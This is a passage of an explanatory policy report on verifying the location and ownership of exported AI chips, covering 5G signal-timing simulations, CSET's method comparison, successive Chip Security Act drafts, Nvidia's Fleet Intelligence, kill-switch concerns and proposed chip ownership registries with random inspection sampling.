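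Rajaraman and colleagues use a 5G service designed for applications such as remote surgery, which need short, predictable delays. Ordinary 5G would not work because devices must wait their turn to transmit, and the wait varies so much that it hides the effect of distance. The researchers set the time limit so that 99.9% of honest replies pass.

In the simulations, the slack was 2.60 ms, enough to hide about 260 km of cable. With ordinary 5G it was 39.28 ms, enough to hide about 3,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. The table shows how many replies each system rejected when the chip was at the end of a relay.

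| Length of relay | Rejected by 5G CATS | Rejected with ordinary 5G |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| 500 km | 100% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 km | 100% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

5G CATS rejected every reply at 300 km or more, but only 27% at 150 km and 1% at 50 km. A single check would therefore be enough to detect a relay between Johor and Shenzhen, but not one between Gdansk and Kaliningrad.

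Repeated checks can catch shorter relays, as long as the system tolerates occasional failures by honest chips. An honest chip that fails one check in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied a rule that permanently disables a chip after one failure, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips. In their own design, a chip gets a short lease to keep computing each time it passes. If it fails, it stops when the lease runs out and starts again after its next pass. The regulator investigates only chips that fail at least nine of their last 1,000 checks.

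This rule flagged none of the 20 honest chips. It flagged all 20 when the relay was 100 km long and 14 of 20 when it was 50 km long. At 100 km, half of the chips took at least 374 checks to flag. These results probably overstate the rule's accuracy slightly, because Rajaraman and colleagues chose the time limits using the same data. They also acknowledge that 20 simulated chips cannot establish how often false alarms would occur in practice.

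The leases also cover chips that stop reporting, since a chip that loses its radio link soon stops working. But a system that can stop chips remotely is riskier than one that only locates them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told Semiconductor Engineering that location verification doesn't really give attackers a new way in, whereas a remote shutdown could. Whoever controlled the shutdown might also use it without anyone else's agreement.

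All these results come from simulations of one chip, 300 metres from its base station, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. A real data centre might have thousands of chips per base station. The results also depend heavily on the carrier's settings. With longer transmission slots, the distance a relay could hide rose from 260 km to 973 km. The simulations also left out the check of the carrier's own records that is supposed to expose a fake base station. The design assumes that nobody can tamper with the package, so it does not solve the problem of copied keys. The radio has to be inside the package, so the design could not help with chips that Nvidia has already sold.

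### CSET's comparison of the options

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, compared the practical options in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It judged each method by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The comparison covered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, as Feldgoise described it to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Geolocation includes GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and signal timing.

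Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also too inaccurate or too hard to verify. This is consistent with the case against GPS and IP addresses, and extends that case to methods that need no signal. A video inspection, for example, shows only what the owner points the camera at.

CSET estimates that signal timing is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart reliably. The Johor data centre, 25 km from the Singapore landmark, is within that margin. The IAPS report cited algorithms with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were very well placed. But half of all errors are larger than the median, and Brass and Aarne noted that most academic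 work on locating machines ignores owners who cheat. For export controls, CSET's figure is safer to plan around, and it is still easily good enough to separate Malaysia from China.

Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not detect more per dollar than signal timing in any scenario. The result depends on how well the model represents smugglers, but it evidently does not depend on a single guess about prices. Timing also becomes relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because an inspector has to travel to every site. CSET describes the cost of a location system as "feasible but non-trivial", which is less optimistic than Brass and Aarne's judgement in 2024.

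CSET nevertheless wants inspections as a supplement, mainly to follow up suspicious readings. Unlike signal timing, an inspection can show whether a chip that has stopped responding is broken or gone, and whether the machine that has been responding is really the chip. BIS can use timing to choose which of thousands of sites to visit, and the visits provide evidence that doesn't depend on the network or the key.

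CSET concludes that location checks would improve enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that they have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. The scale of smuggling is also uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but such estimates depend on guesses about the cases that investigators missed.

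Because of this uncertainty, CSET suggests that if policymakers require location checks, BIS should at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, rather than prescribe one technology. Companies could then develop and test their own systems. After a trial period, BIS could make the best methods compulsory or keep leaving the choice to companies.

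## What would the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own programme require?

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would require location checks or other safeguards for AI chips sold abroad. The first version required location verification. Later versions let the Commerce Department choose the method, which is closer to CSET's advice not to prescribe one technology at first. As of 5 December 2026, the act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 30 November, Nvidia had announced that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

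### The bills of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, a week later. The main requirement has the same wording in both bills.

The Senate bill identifies the chips by BIS's export control classification numbers. Number 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Numbers 3A001.z and 4A003.z cover products that BIS lists under another heading but that also meet its thresholds for AI chips. The bill would therefore add duties only for chips that BIS already controls.

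The duties would arrive in stages:

- Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce must require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.
- Within the same 180 days, Commerce must require licence holders to report signs of diversion or tampering.
- Within a year, Commerce and the Department of Defense must assess whether chips need further safeguards.
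- Within two years of finishing that assessment, Commerce must require any further safeguards that it considers appropriate.

The first stage covers some chips that are already abroad. US export rules define an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If the neocloud in the Johor example closed and another Malaysian company took over its 1,024 chips, the chips would need location verification before the transfer, even if they had been in the same building for years. Without a transfer, they would not need it. A sale that changed only the chips' legal owner, while the same neocloud kept running the servers, might not count as a transfer.

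The second round of safeguards could have covered much more than location. The assessment had to examine ways to prevent tampering, ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips, and "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing. Workload verification is the only item in any version of the bill that deals directly with how a customer uses the chips. A marked-up draft of 15 July 2025, also titled *Chip Security Act* (2025), deletes both this item and the one on modifying chips.

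### What the later drafts changed

The July draft also doubled the first deadline to one year and widened the definition of a safeguard. The May bills had required mechanisms "that implement location verification". The July draft lists several acceptable kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips and keeps them under its continuous control;
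- ping-based location verification with a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce considers good enough to verify a chip's location.

The second option suits large American cloud companies, which could certify their continuous control of their own data centres abroad instead of installing anything on the chips. It is also the only listed method that produces evidence about who runs the servers, because a company that certifies its control confirms that it is the operator. The certificate would not identify the company's tenants.

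In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that audits are the bill's weak point. Rehman disclaims legal expertise but quotes the bill at length. The bill calls only for "periodic" audits, and an owner that knows when auditors are coming can move whatever it wants to hide. Rehman would add random or very short-notice visits, like those nuclear inspectors make. CSET judged physical inspections secure, but that judgement would not apply to inspections the owner could prepare for.

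Huizenga prepared another version in August 2025 as an addition to that year's defence bill. This version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), is a discussion draft with some details still unresolved. For example, it would give Commerce two years to assess further safeguards but require it to send Congress the results after one year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text on 26 March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the next defence bill. Under this amendment, Commerce would study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days, and issue a final rule within a year. The safeguards could vary by region and by company, so Commerce could require signal timing from a new reseller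 in South-East Asia but accept a certificate from a large American cloud company.

The May 2025 bills required Commerce to impose any further safeguards it found appropriate ("shall"), but both 2026 versions make this optional ("may"). The assessment is also due later, after two years, and Commerce then has up to two more years to act on it. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first safeguards could arrive as late as December 2027 and improved ones as late as December 2030. Rehman wants Commerce to move much faster.

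### Who must report after a resale?

The Senate bill of May 2025 would place the reporting duty on anyone who has received a licence "or other authorization" to export, re-export or transfer the chips. They would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip is somewhere other than the place named in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that somebody has tampered with it or tried to.

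The clause about users matters most for the question of control, because it applies even if the chip has not moved. But the duty to report stays with the holder of the authorisation when the chips change hands. Suppose the server builder held the licence for the Johor chips, which then went through the reseller to the leasing company. If the leasing company secretly sold them to a front company next door, the server builder would have to report the sale only if it received credible news of it. The clause would not require the leasing company to report its own sale unless it also held an authorisation. If the chips had needed no authorisation, nobody would have the duty.

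The committee's version replaces credible information as the trigger for a report. In the passage that Rehman quotes, Commerce must issue a rule that requires a report whenever a safeguard fails to confirm that a chip "has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern". The company first gets reasonable time to check or repair the safeguard. This is an improvement in one respect, because a chip that stops responding would lead to a report even without evidence of where it went, which helps against smugglers who block the connection.

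The new trigger is also narrower because a change of user inside a permitted country no longer sets it off. The June 2026 amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country that Commerce adds, so a company cannot be one. If a Beijing company secretly bought the neocloud in Johor, the chips would still be in Malaysia and the safeguard would not detect the purchase.

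Some of the bill's supporters described it more broadly. Shortly before the committee's vote, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, said the bill would detect and prevent smuggling to unauthorised countries "and end-users". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who also supports the bill, was closer to the 2026 text when she said at a hearing in December that she wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

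The June amendment also weakens the duty to report, which the committee's version made compulsory. Under the amendment, the final rule "may" include a reporting requirement, and Commerce would ask for public comments on which kinds of company it should cover. So on the 2026 wording, who must report after a resale depends on a rule that Commerce has yet to write.

### Could Commerce verify ownership and keep a record?

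The Senate bill gives Commerce three powers that together could support a registry. Commerce may verify "the ownership and location" of a chip after export, in whatever way it thinks appropriate. It may keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current end user. It may also require licence holders to supply the information needed for that record.

The July 2025 draft keeps all three powers unchanged, as does the August draft, except for a question inserted in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The possible answers, also in brackets, are a record of the export or transfer, or a record of the licence or application. The type of record matters because a record of exports would be complete on the day the chips arrived in Malaysia and then slowly go out of date, while a record of current end users would need a new entry each time the chips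 went to someone else.

The committee's version keeps the record optional. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory because it would help enforcement now and might help verify treaties later. The committee's version also widens the group that must supply information. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), companies that produce, sell or transfer the chips without needing a licence would have to answer requests from Commerce. The budget office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects these companies to have the information readily available. That seems right for a distributor's sales records, but it is less certain that a reseller would know what its customer did with the chips.

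The June 2026 amendment keeps the power to verify ownership and has the longest list of people who must supply information. The list covers anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. It would clearly cover the Singapore reseller, and it might cover the neocloud in Johor, which helps keep the chips secure. It would not cover the tenant, which does none of these things.

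Each version in the table would let Commerce keep a record of locations and end users, but none would require it to. "Licence holders" includes companies with another form of authorisation.

| Version | First safeguards due | Who reports diversion | Who supplies data for the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bills | 180 days | Licence holders | Licence holders |
| July and August 2025 drafts | One year | Licence holders | Licence holders |
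| March 2026 committee version | One year | Left to a rule, which must require reports | Also producers and sellers that need no licence |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | Left to a rule, which may require reports | Anyone in the supply chain, from designer to distributor |

These powers would let Commerce learn much more than it knows now, but they leave the central terms vague. The bills do not specify whether "ownership" means the name on the title or the people behind it, and they do not define "end-user". US export rules generally use that term for the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. In Johor, the neocloud receives and runs the servers, while the tenant uses them without receiving them. An official filling in the record would most likely list the neocloud as the end-user.

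It is also unclear whether Commerce would have the staff to keep an up-to-date record of every exported AI chip. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the committee's version would require ten more full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 each per year, or $12 million in total by 2031. It listed their work as writing regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. The list does not include keeping such a record, so the CBO probably assumed that BIS would not build one, or that it would cost very little.

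### From a unanimous committee to the defence bill

The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for H.R. 3447 and still lists passage by the full House as pending. The unanimous vote shows that the idea has support in both parties. But the committee voted after the changes that gave industry more time and more choice, so the result is not evidence that the stricter bill of May 2025 would have done as well.

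The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, legislators moved to add three export-control measures to it, including the Chip Security Act. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

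Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the three bills.

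The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also deals with remote access, and the MATCH Act, which covers chip-making equipment. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". That fits the 2026 versions, in which signal timing is one of several options.

On 5 December, the Chip Security Act was very likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. Its exact wording also mattered because the committee's version and the June amendment differ over whether companies must report a failed check.

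### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has its own way to put location checks on chips that does not depend on Congress. In December 2025 it presented the software that became Fleet Intelligence as an optional service for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers, which collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to a portal that Nvidia hosts. There the operator can see all its chips at once.

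Most of the readings are about maintenance, including power use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, how fast data moves through its memory, the condition of the links between chips, software settings and errors. The location estimate comes from signal delays to Nvidia's servers. Free Malaysia Today reported at the launch that the estimate would be about as precise as those from other internet-based services, and that Nvidia would offer it first on Blackwell chips while looking for ways to cover older ones.

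The maintenance readings might be more useful for attribution than the location. Suppose inspectors suspected that somebody had trained a forbidden model in Johor in the spring. A record of activity could show that all 1,024 chips had run at full power for six weeks, which would be consistent with a large training run. Because the agent measures the hardware, its readings would look the same whichever company had rented the servers, but the neocloud's contracts for those weeks could identify the tenant.

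On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to adopt the software. According to Faisal, it can track processors for US government audits, so the operator would no longer be the only party with an interest in the results. Nvidia hosts the portal and the servers that do the timing, and US officials could examine the records in an audit. Audit access differs from a live feed to BIS, which would let officials notice a missing chip without first deciding to audit someone. Faisal does not say when the requirement starts.

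The requirement sensibly begins with the companies whose chips are easiest to rent out to others. It does not cover a company that runs chips for itself, or a reseller with chips in a warehouse. It may also be hard to enforce on neoclouds that are not Nvidia's direct customers. The neocloud in Johor leases its chips from a company that bought them from a reseller, so it has no sales contract with Nvidia. Nvidia might have to rely on its influence over future supplies or software support.

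Even a neocloud that installs the agent could leave it off some of its servers. If it reported only 900 of its 1,024 chips, the portal would show 900 chips in Johor and no sign of a problem. Only an independent count of its chips would reveal the other 124.

Voltgrid News reported that the tool covered 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia announced the requirement. That is about 1.4% of the roughly seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and Nvidia has sold many more since then. The total is based on figures from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said that the company had shipped four million Hopper GPUs and six million Blackwell GPUs, counting each Blackwell chip as two GPUs. The 100,000 GPUs are also less than a quarter of the number that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025, by the estimate that Tavenner cites. Because the software was optional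 before the announcement, the operators that chose it were presumably among the least likely to have something to hide.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, its largest member by value, seems to have been less pessimistic in private. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who helped to write the bill, that the tracking requirements were technically doable.

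Nvidia's public actions are consistent with the legislator's account of a private conversation, which is not strong evidence by itself, especially since he supports the bill. Nvidia had already said that a software method was feasible to develop when it told its foreign neocloud customers to adopt software that checks location. It would be unlikely to tell them that if it thought such checks were infeasible.

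The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different tasks. Estimating which country a modern chip is in is clearly feasible if its operator cooperates. Reliably locating every covered chip, including older models, chips behind strict firewalls and chips whose owners are trying to cheat, is much harder, and nobody has demonstrated it. The bill no longer depends on the harder task. The June 2026 amendment requires safeguards that are "technically feasible" and cost-effective, and if timing would not work at a particular site, Commerce could accept audits instead. The association's objection is therefore stronger against the bill of May 2025 than against the text that Congress was considering in December 2026.

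That flexibility weakens enforcement, because a mechanism that depends on the operator's cooperation will produce many readings from honest companies and few from smugglers. The readings would still be useful because they would reduce the number of chips that BIS had to worry about, but BIS would learn little from them about chips that had never reported.

### Back doors and kill switches

Some opponents worry less about whether tracking works than about whether it might also allow back doors, which are hidden ways into a device, or kill switches, which are remote ways to disable it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained back doors. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to satisfy earlier US limits. The regulator cited US legislators' calls for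 tracking features in exported chips.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer argued publicly that chips should have neither back doors nor kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit them. The summons does not establish that China had found a flaw, since China had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, but it did show that a proposal in Congress could damage Nvidia's business before becoming law.

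The concern had some basis in the bills as introduced. They did not limit kill switches, and their instruction to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips could easily have led to a kill switch. The July 2025 draft removed that instruction and added a clause about kill switches and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Under this clause, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality. The June 2026 amendment contains the same clause and another saying that the bill is not an order to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

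These clauses limit what the bill itself obliges Commerce to do. Although they are often taken for a ban, they do not forbid Nvidia to build a kill switch, and the June amendment expressly preserves Commerce's powers under other laws. They would, however, make it difficult to use the bill to impose a design such as 5G CATS, which needs a radio inside the chip's package and stops the chip when its lease runs out.

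A timing check alone gives its operator no control over a chip. Free Malaysia Today reported that software experts thought Nvidia could add location checks without compromising its products' security. Fleet Intelligence requires somewhat more trust, because its agent runs on the customer's servers and sends out data on how busy they are, which might be useful to a competitor. Nvidia said at the launch that the agent would only read data from the GPUs and could not change anything, and that customers would be able to inspect its source code. Inspecting the code lets customers check what the agent sends, but not what Nvidia or a government auditor does with the data.

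Buyers who remain worried could turn to Chinese suppliers. American companies would then lose sales, and BIS would have fewer chips to track. FDD Action cites Chris McGuire, a former US official, who said that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If so, few buyers could switch without a large loss of performance. But the comparison is between single top-end chips, and a buyer may care more about price and availability. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce would assess foreign competition every year. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies, but would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

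### Location without context

Another objection is that a chip's location means little unless officials know where the chip should be and who should have it. The May 2025 bills partly addressed this by comparing the chip's actual place and user with those in the licence application. The June 2026 amendment mainly compares the chip's location with a list of countries, which is easier to automate but discards the information about the user. Supporters can reasonably reply that smuggling into China is the most urgent problem and that a list of countries is enough to detect it. For anything else, officials would need the record of end users, which Commerce could decide never to create. Without that record, an official with a reading from Johor would have to look for a licence file, which might not exist, to find out who was supposed to have the chip.

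## What would a chip ownership registry record, and how would it be checked?

An official in that position would want a chip ownership registry, but none yet covers all advanced AI chips. Researchers have been proposing one since 2023, first for arms control and then to enforce export controls.

### From treaties to export controls

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that would let governments check whether anyone had trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Each chip would keep occasional records of what it was training, and inspectors would read these records on a random sample of a company's chips. A company could evade the system by owning chips that inspectors didn't know about. Shavit therefore includes a "chip owner directory", which links each chip's unique ID to its owner and needs an update whenever someone resells or damages a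 chip.

The same year, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, worked out how inspectors could verify such accounts with methods they already use on nuclear material. Under Baker's hypothetical agreement, states would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and of the machines that make the chips. Baker presented this as evidence that reliable verification was possible, not as a recommended policy.

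*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, an October 2023 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, applied the registry idea to export controls. In it, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that BIS run the registry itself and inspect a random sample of exported chips. CNAS researchers repeated the proposal in February 2024. In April 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, examined whether the US government could make registration compulsory. It thought registering new chips would be fairly easy, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market, but tracking resales between foreign companies would require a drastic expansion of US rules.

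*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains why treaty verification would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, whereas the chips all come through a narrow supply chain. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a more modest proposal that exporters notify BIS of advanced chip exports.

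By 2026 registries were a common part of larger plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry as feasible in the near term and compares it to nuclear material accounting. Avellar and Grunewald want one so that BIS can pick chips to inspect. The proposed registry's purpose had changed in the three years since Shavit's paper. Shavit's directory was only a list for choosing chips, and the chips' own records were to provide the evidence about training. The export-control versions keep the list but drop those records, so they can help find missing chips but cannot show what anyone did with the chips that are present.

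### The life of an entry

Shavit's minimum entry has only an ID and an owner. To support location checks, a registry would also need the chip's declared site, its model and performance, and a public key that lets a landmark verify signatures made with the chip's secret key. It would also help to record the operator, any export licence, the chip's status and its previous owners. The table covers one of the 1,024 chips in the Johor example.

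| Event | Who reports it | What changes in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Nvidia | New entry with ID, public key, model and performance |
| First sale | Nvidia and the server builder | Owner |
| Resale | The reseller and the leasing company | Owner, site and operator |
| Repair | The leasing company and the repairer | Status and temporary site; a new chip takes its place in the server |
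| Scrapping | The leasing company and a witness | Status, after which nobody can reuse the ID |

A treaty registry would have to start tracking chips before they are finished. A factory makes chips on silicon wafers, which other companies cut up and package. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories able to make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, and proposes that each company account for what it receives and passes on, with the last holder responsible for anything that disappears. Baker suggests also monitoring the factory's machines and its purchases of materials, so that it cannot understate its output. Semiconductor Engineering reports that chip companies have sometimes sent employees to watch the production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. BIS could start with Nvidia's finished chips, since it has less reason than a treaty inspector to suspect a factory of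 making chips in secret.

Both the buyer and the seller should have to confirm every resale. Suppose the leasing company smuggles 124 of its chips to Shenzhen. If only the seller had to confirm, it could record a sale to a respectable company in Penang, which would then be responsible for the missing chips. If the buyer also had to confirm, the Penang company would refuse, and the leasing company would remain responsible. If only the buyer had to confirm, a mistyped serial number could transfer another owner's chip, and a front company could claim chips it had never received. Requiring the seller's confirmation also makes a second company liable for a false entry.

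Signatures from both the buyer and the seller do not help when the two are working together. The registry could also require the buyer to switch on each chip and have it sign a challenge, which would show that the buyer has it. This is reasonable for a neocloud but not for a reseller whose chips are still in boxes, so the registry would have to accept a provisional entry for those chips until somebody installs them.

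Owners could also claim that missing chips were sent for repair, but this is easy to check against normal failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, Johor would send back about five chips a year, so a report of 100 failures would justify a visit.

Scrapping is harder to check afterwards, because an owner can claim to have melted down a chip that is now working somewhere else. Baker proposes that inspectors or cameras monitor the destruction, or that owners first store old chips until they are obsolete. Shavit proposes investigating any owner that reports losing or destroying many chips.

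### Who should keep the registry?

CSET argues that one entity should be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and for verifying that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. Otherwise, this information would be split among different parties. If the leasing company in Johor legally sold 200 chips to a company in Kuala Lumpur, the server builder's licence file would still list Johor as their site, so the server builder would find an accurate reading from Kuala Lumpur suspicious. If those chips later went to Shenzhen, their latest owner would be best placed to notice, but that owner might be the smuggler.

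CSET would accept BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party as keeper of the registry. BIS has the legal powers and has experience keeping commercial data confidential. But it is short of staff, and a foreign government may not want an American enforcement agency to hold a list of the AI chips in its data centres.

Nvidia would find the technical side of running a registry easier. It already knows the identity of every chip it makes, and it can reach many of them through Fleet Intelligence. However, Nvidia would be reporting on its own customers, and might lose sales by doing it well. A registry at each designer would also split the records of any neocloud with both Nvidia and AMD chips, and somebody would have to combine them to work out its total computing power.

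For a treaty, Shavit envisions a chip directory that all sides trust, with an international consortium monitoring the supply chain. Washington and Beijing could both accept an independent body, but it would take years to create and would depend on governments to punish violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to record chips on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can secretly rewrite. That might reassure governments that distrust each other, but it would keep entries from being altered later without checking that they were accurate when recorded.

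Different organizations can keep the registry and check chip locations. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest, whoever keeps the record. For export controls, the most practical arrangement is probably for BIS to keep the legal record, Nvidia and AMD to supply the first entries, and a certified contractor to check chip locations. China would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement for a treaty.

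### The partial registries that already exist

BIS could start a registry with the export filings and licence applications it already has. Avellar and Grunewald note that the Census Bureau and the customs service can also see the filings, but the public cannot. These records only give totals for past shipments, so an inspector in Johor could use them to learn that 1,024 chips had arrived, but not whether the 1,024 chips in the racks were the same ones.

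Data centres that BIS has pre-approved, called validated end users, keep inventory logs that are much closer to a registry. But the logs cover only those data centres. If a chip leaves, the log can show that it has gone but not who has it next.

Other records cover parts of the chain. Some chip factories must send BIS quarterly reports about certain companies whose designs they manufacture. Exporters of some high-performance computers must report after shipment, and CNAS suggested this requirement as a model for the chip registry. The licensing policy for H200 sales to China requires exporters and recipients to provide lists of remote-access customers in countries of concern, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. An ordinary ownership registry would not have this information about tenants, but IAPS doubts its value because BIS has "almost zero leverage" once the chips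 are in China.

The newest records will come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS should therefore receive an application or a report for every lawful new shipment to Malaysia. It will not automatically learn about chips that are smuggled in, or about chips that were already there and have not been transferred.

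These records have different formats, cover different companies and describe different points in time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a central registry would let officials compare them and notice contradictions. For example, a reseller might report selling 1,024 chips to a company whose own inventory lists only 900.

### Checking the entries

The easiest check is to read a chip's serial number and compare it with the registry. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, so an inspector can read it electronically as well as on the label. A match confirms that the owner still has the chip and has not secretly resold it, unless somebody has forged the number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming the result through attestation by the working chip. Attestation is harder to fake because it relies on a secret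 key that only an expert attack could copy, whereas an owner can move a sticker to another chip in minutes.

Inspectors can do both checks at the data centre and also look for tampering, but they need to guard against staged visits. Shavit suggests that owners who do not want strangers near their servers could instead remove a server's storage drives and take it to a neutral site.

Random return requests require owners to send in chips for inspection. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from the registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would compare each chip with its registry entry, check for swapped labels and replicas, and return it. BIS would investigate if a chip arrived late or not at all. The requests would start in a few places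 with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

In Johor, the request would go to the leasing company, which owns the chips but does not have them. CNAS would make the owner responsible for arranging the return with whoever has the chips, in this case the neocloud. The neocloud would have to remove a GPU from a server its tenant may be using, although BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock.

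CNAS's programme would request the return of one in every 2,000 GPUs. CNAS originally estimated that data centres replace about 5% of their GPUs each year, or 100 in 2,000, but the measured rate is 0.45%, or nine in 2,000. Returns would therefore add more to the normal work of replacing chips than CNAS expected, but still not much.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of returns as high, while CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than signal timing. The main weakness is that the 48-hour deadline might leave enough time to bring back a smuggled chip. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a well-organised smuggler might be able to retrieve one chip, carry it to Johor and post it from there in time, and the courier's receipt would look normal. Retrieving hundreds at once would be much harder, but the smuggler only has to retrieve the few that BIS asks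 for.

### How many chips to check

BIS does not have to check every chip to detect a large diversion. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing. Each random check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is still there. The probability that all *n* checks do so is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times, which gives:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 2% of the chips are missing, 150 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that every check finds its chip is 0.98^150, or about 5%. This holds for a fleet of 10,000 chips or 10 million, because only the missing share matters. In the Johor smuggling example, where 124 of 1,024 chips are gone, 24 random checks would give the same 95% chance.

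CNAS rearranged the formula to calculate how many checks BIS would need. To have a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips out of a million, BIS would need 229 checks, or about 460 a year to have that chance in every six-month period. With 10 million chips, the same 10,000 would be only 0.1% of the total, and BIS would need about 5,000 checks a year.

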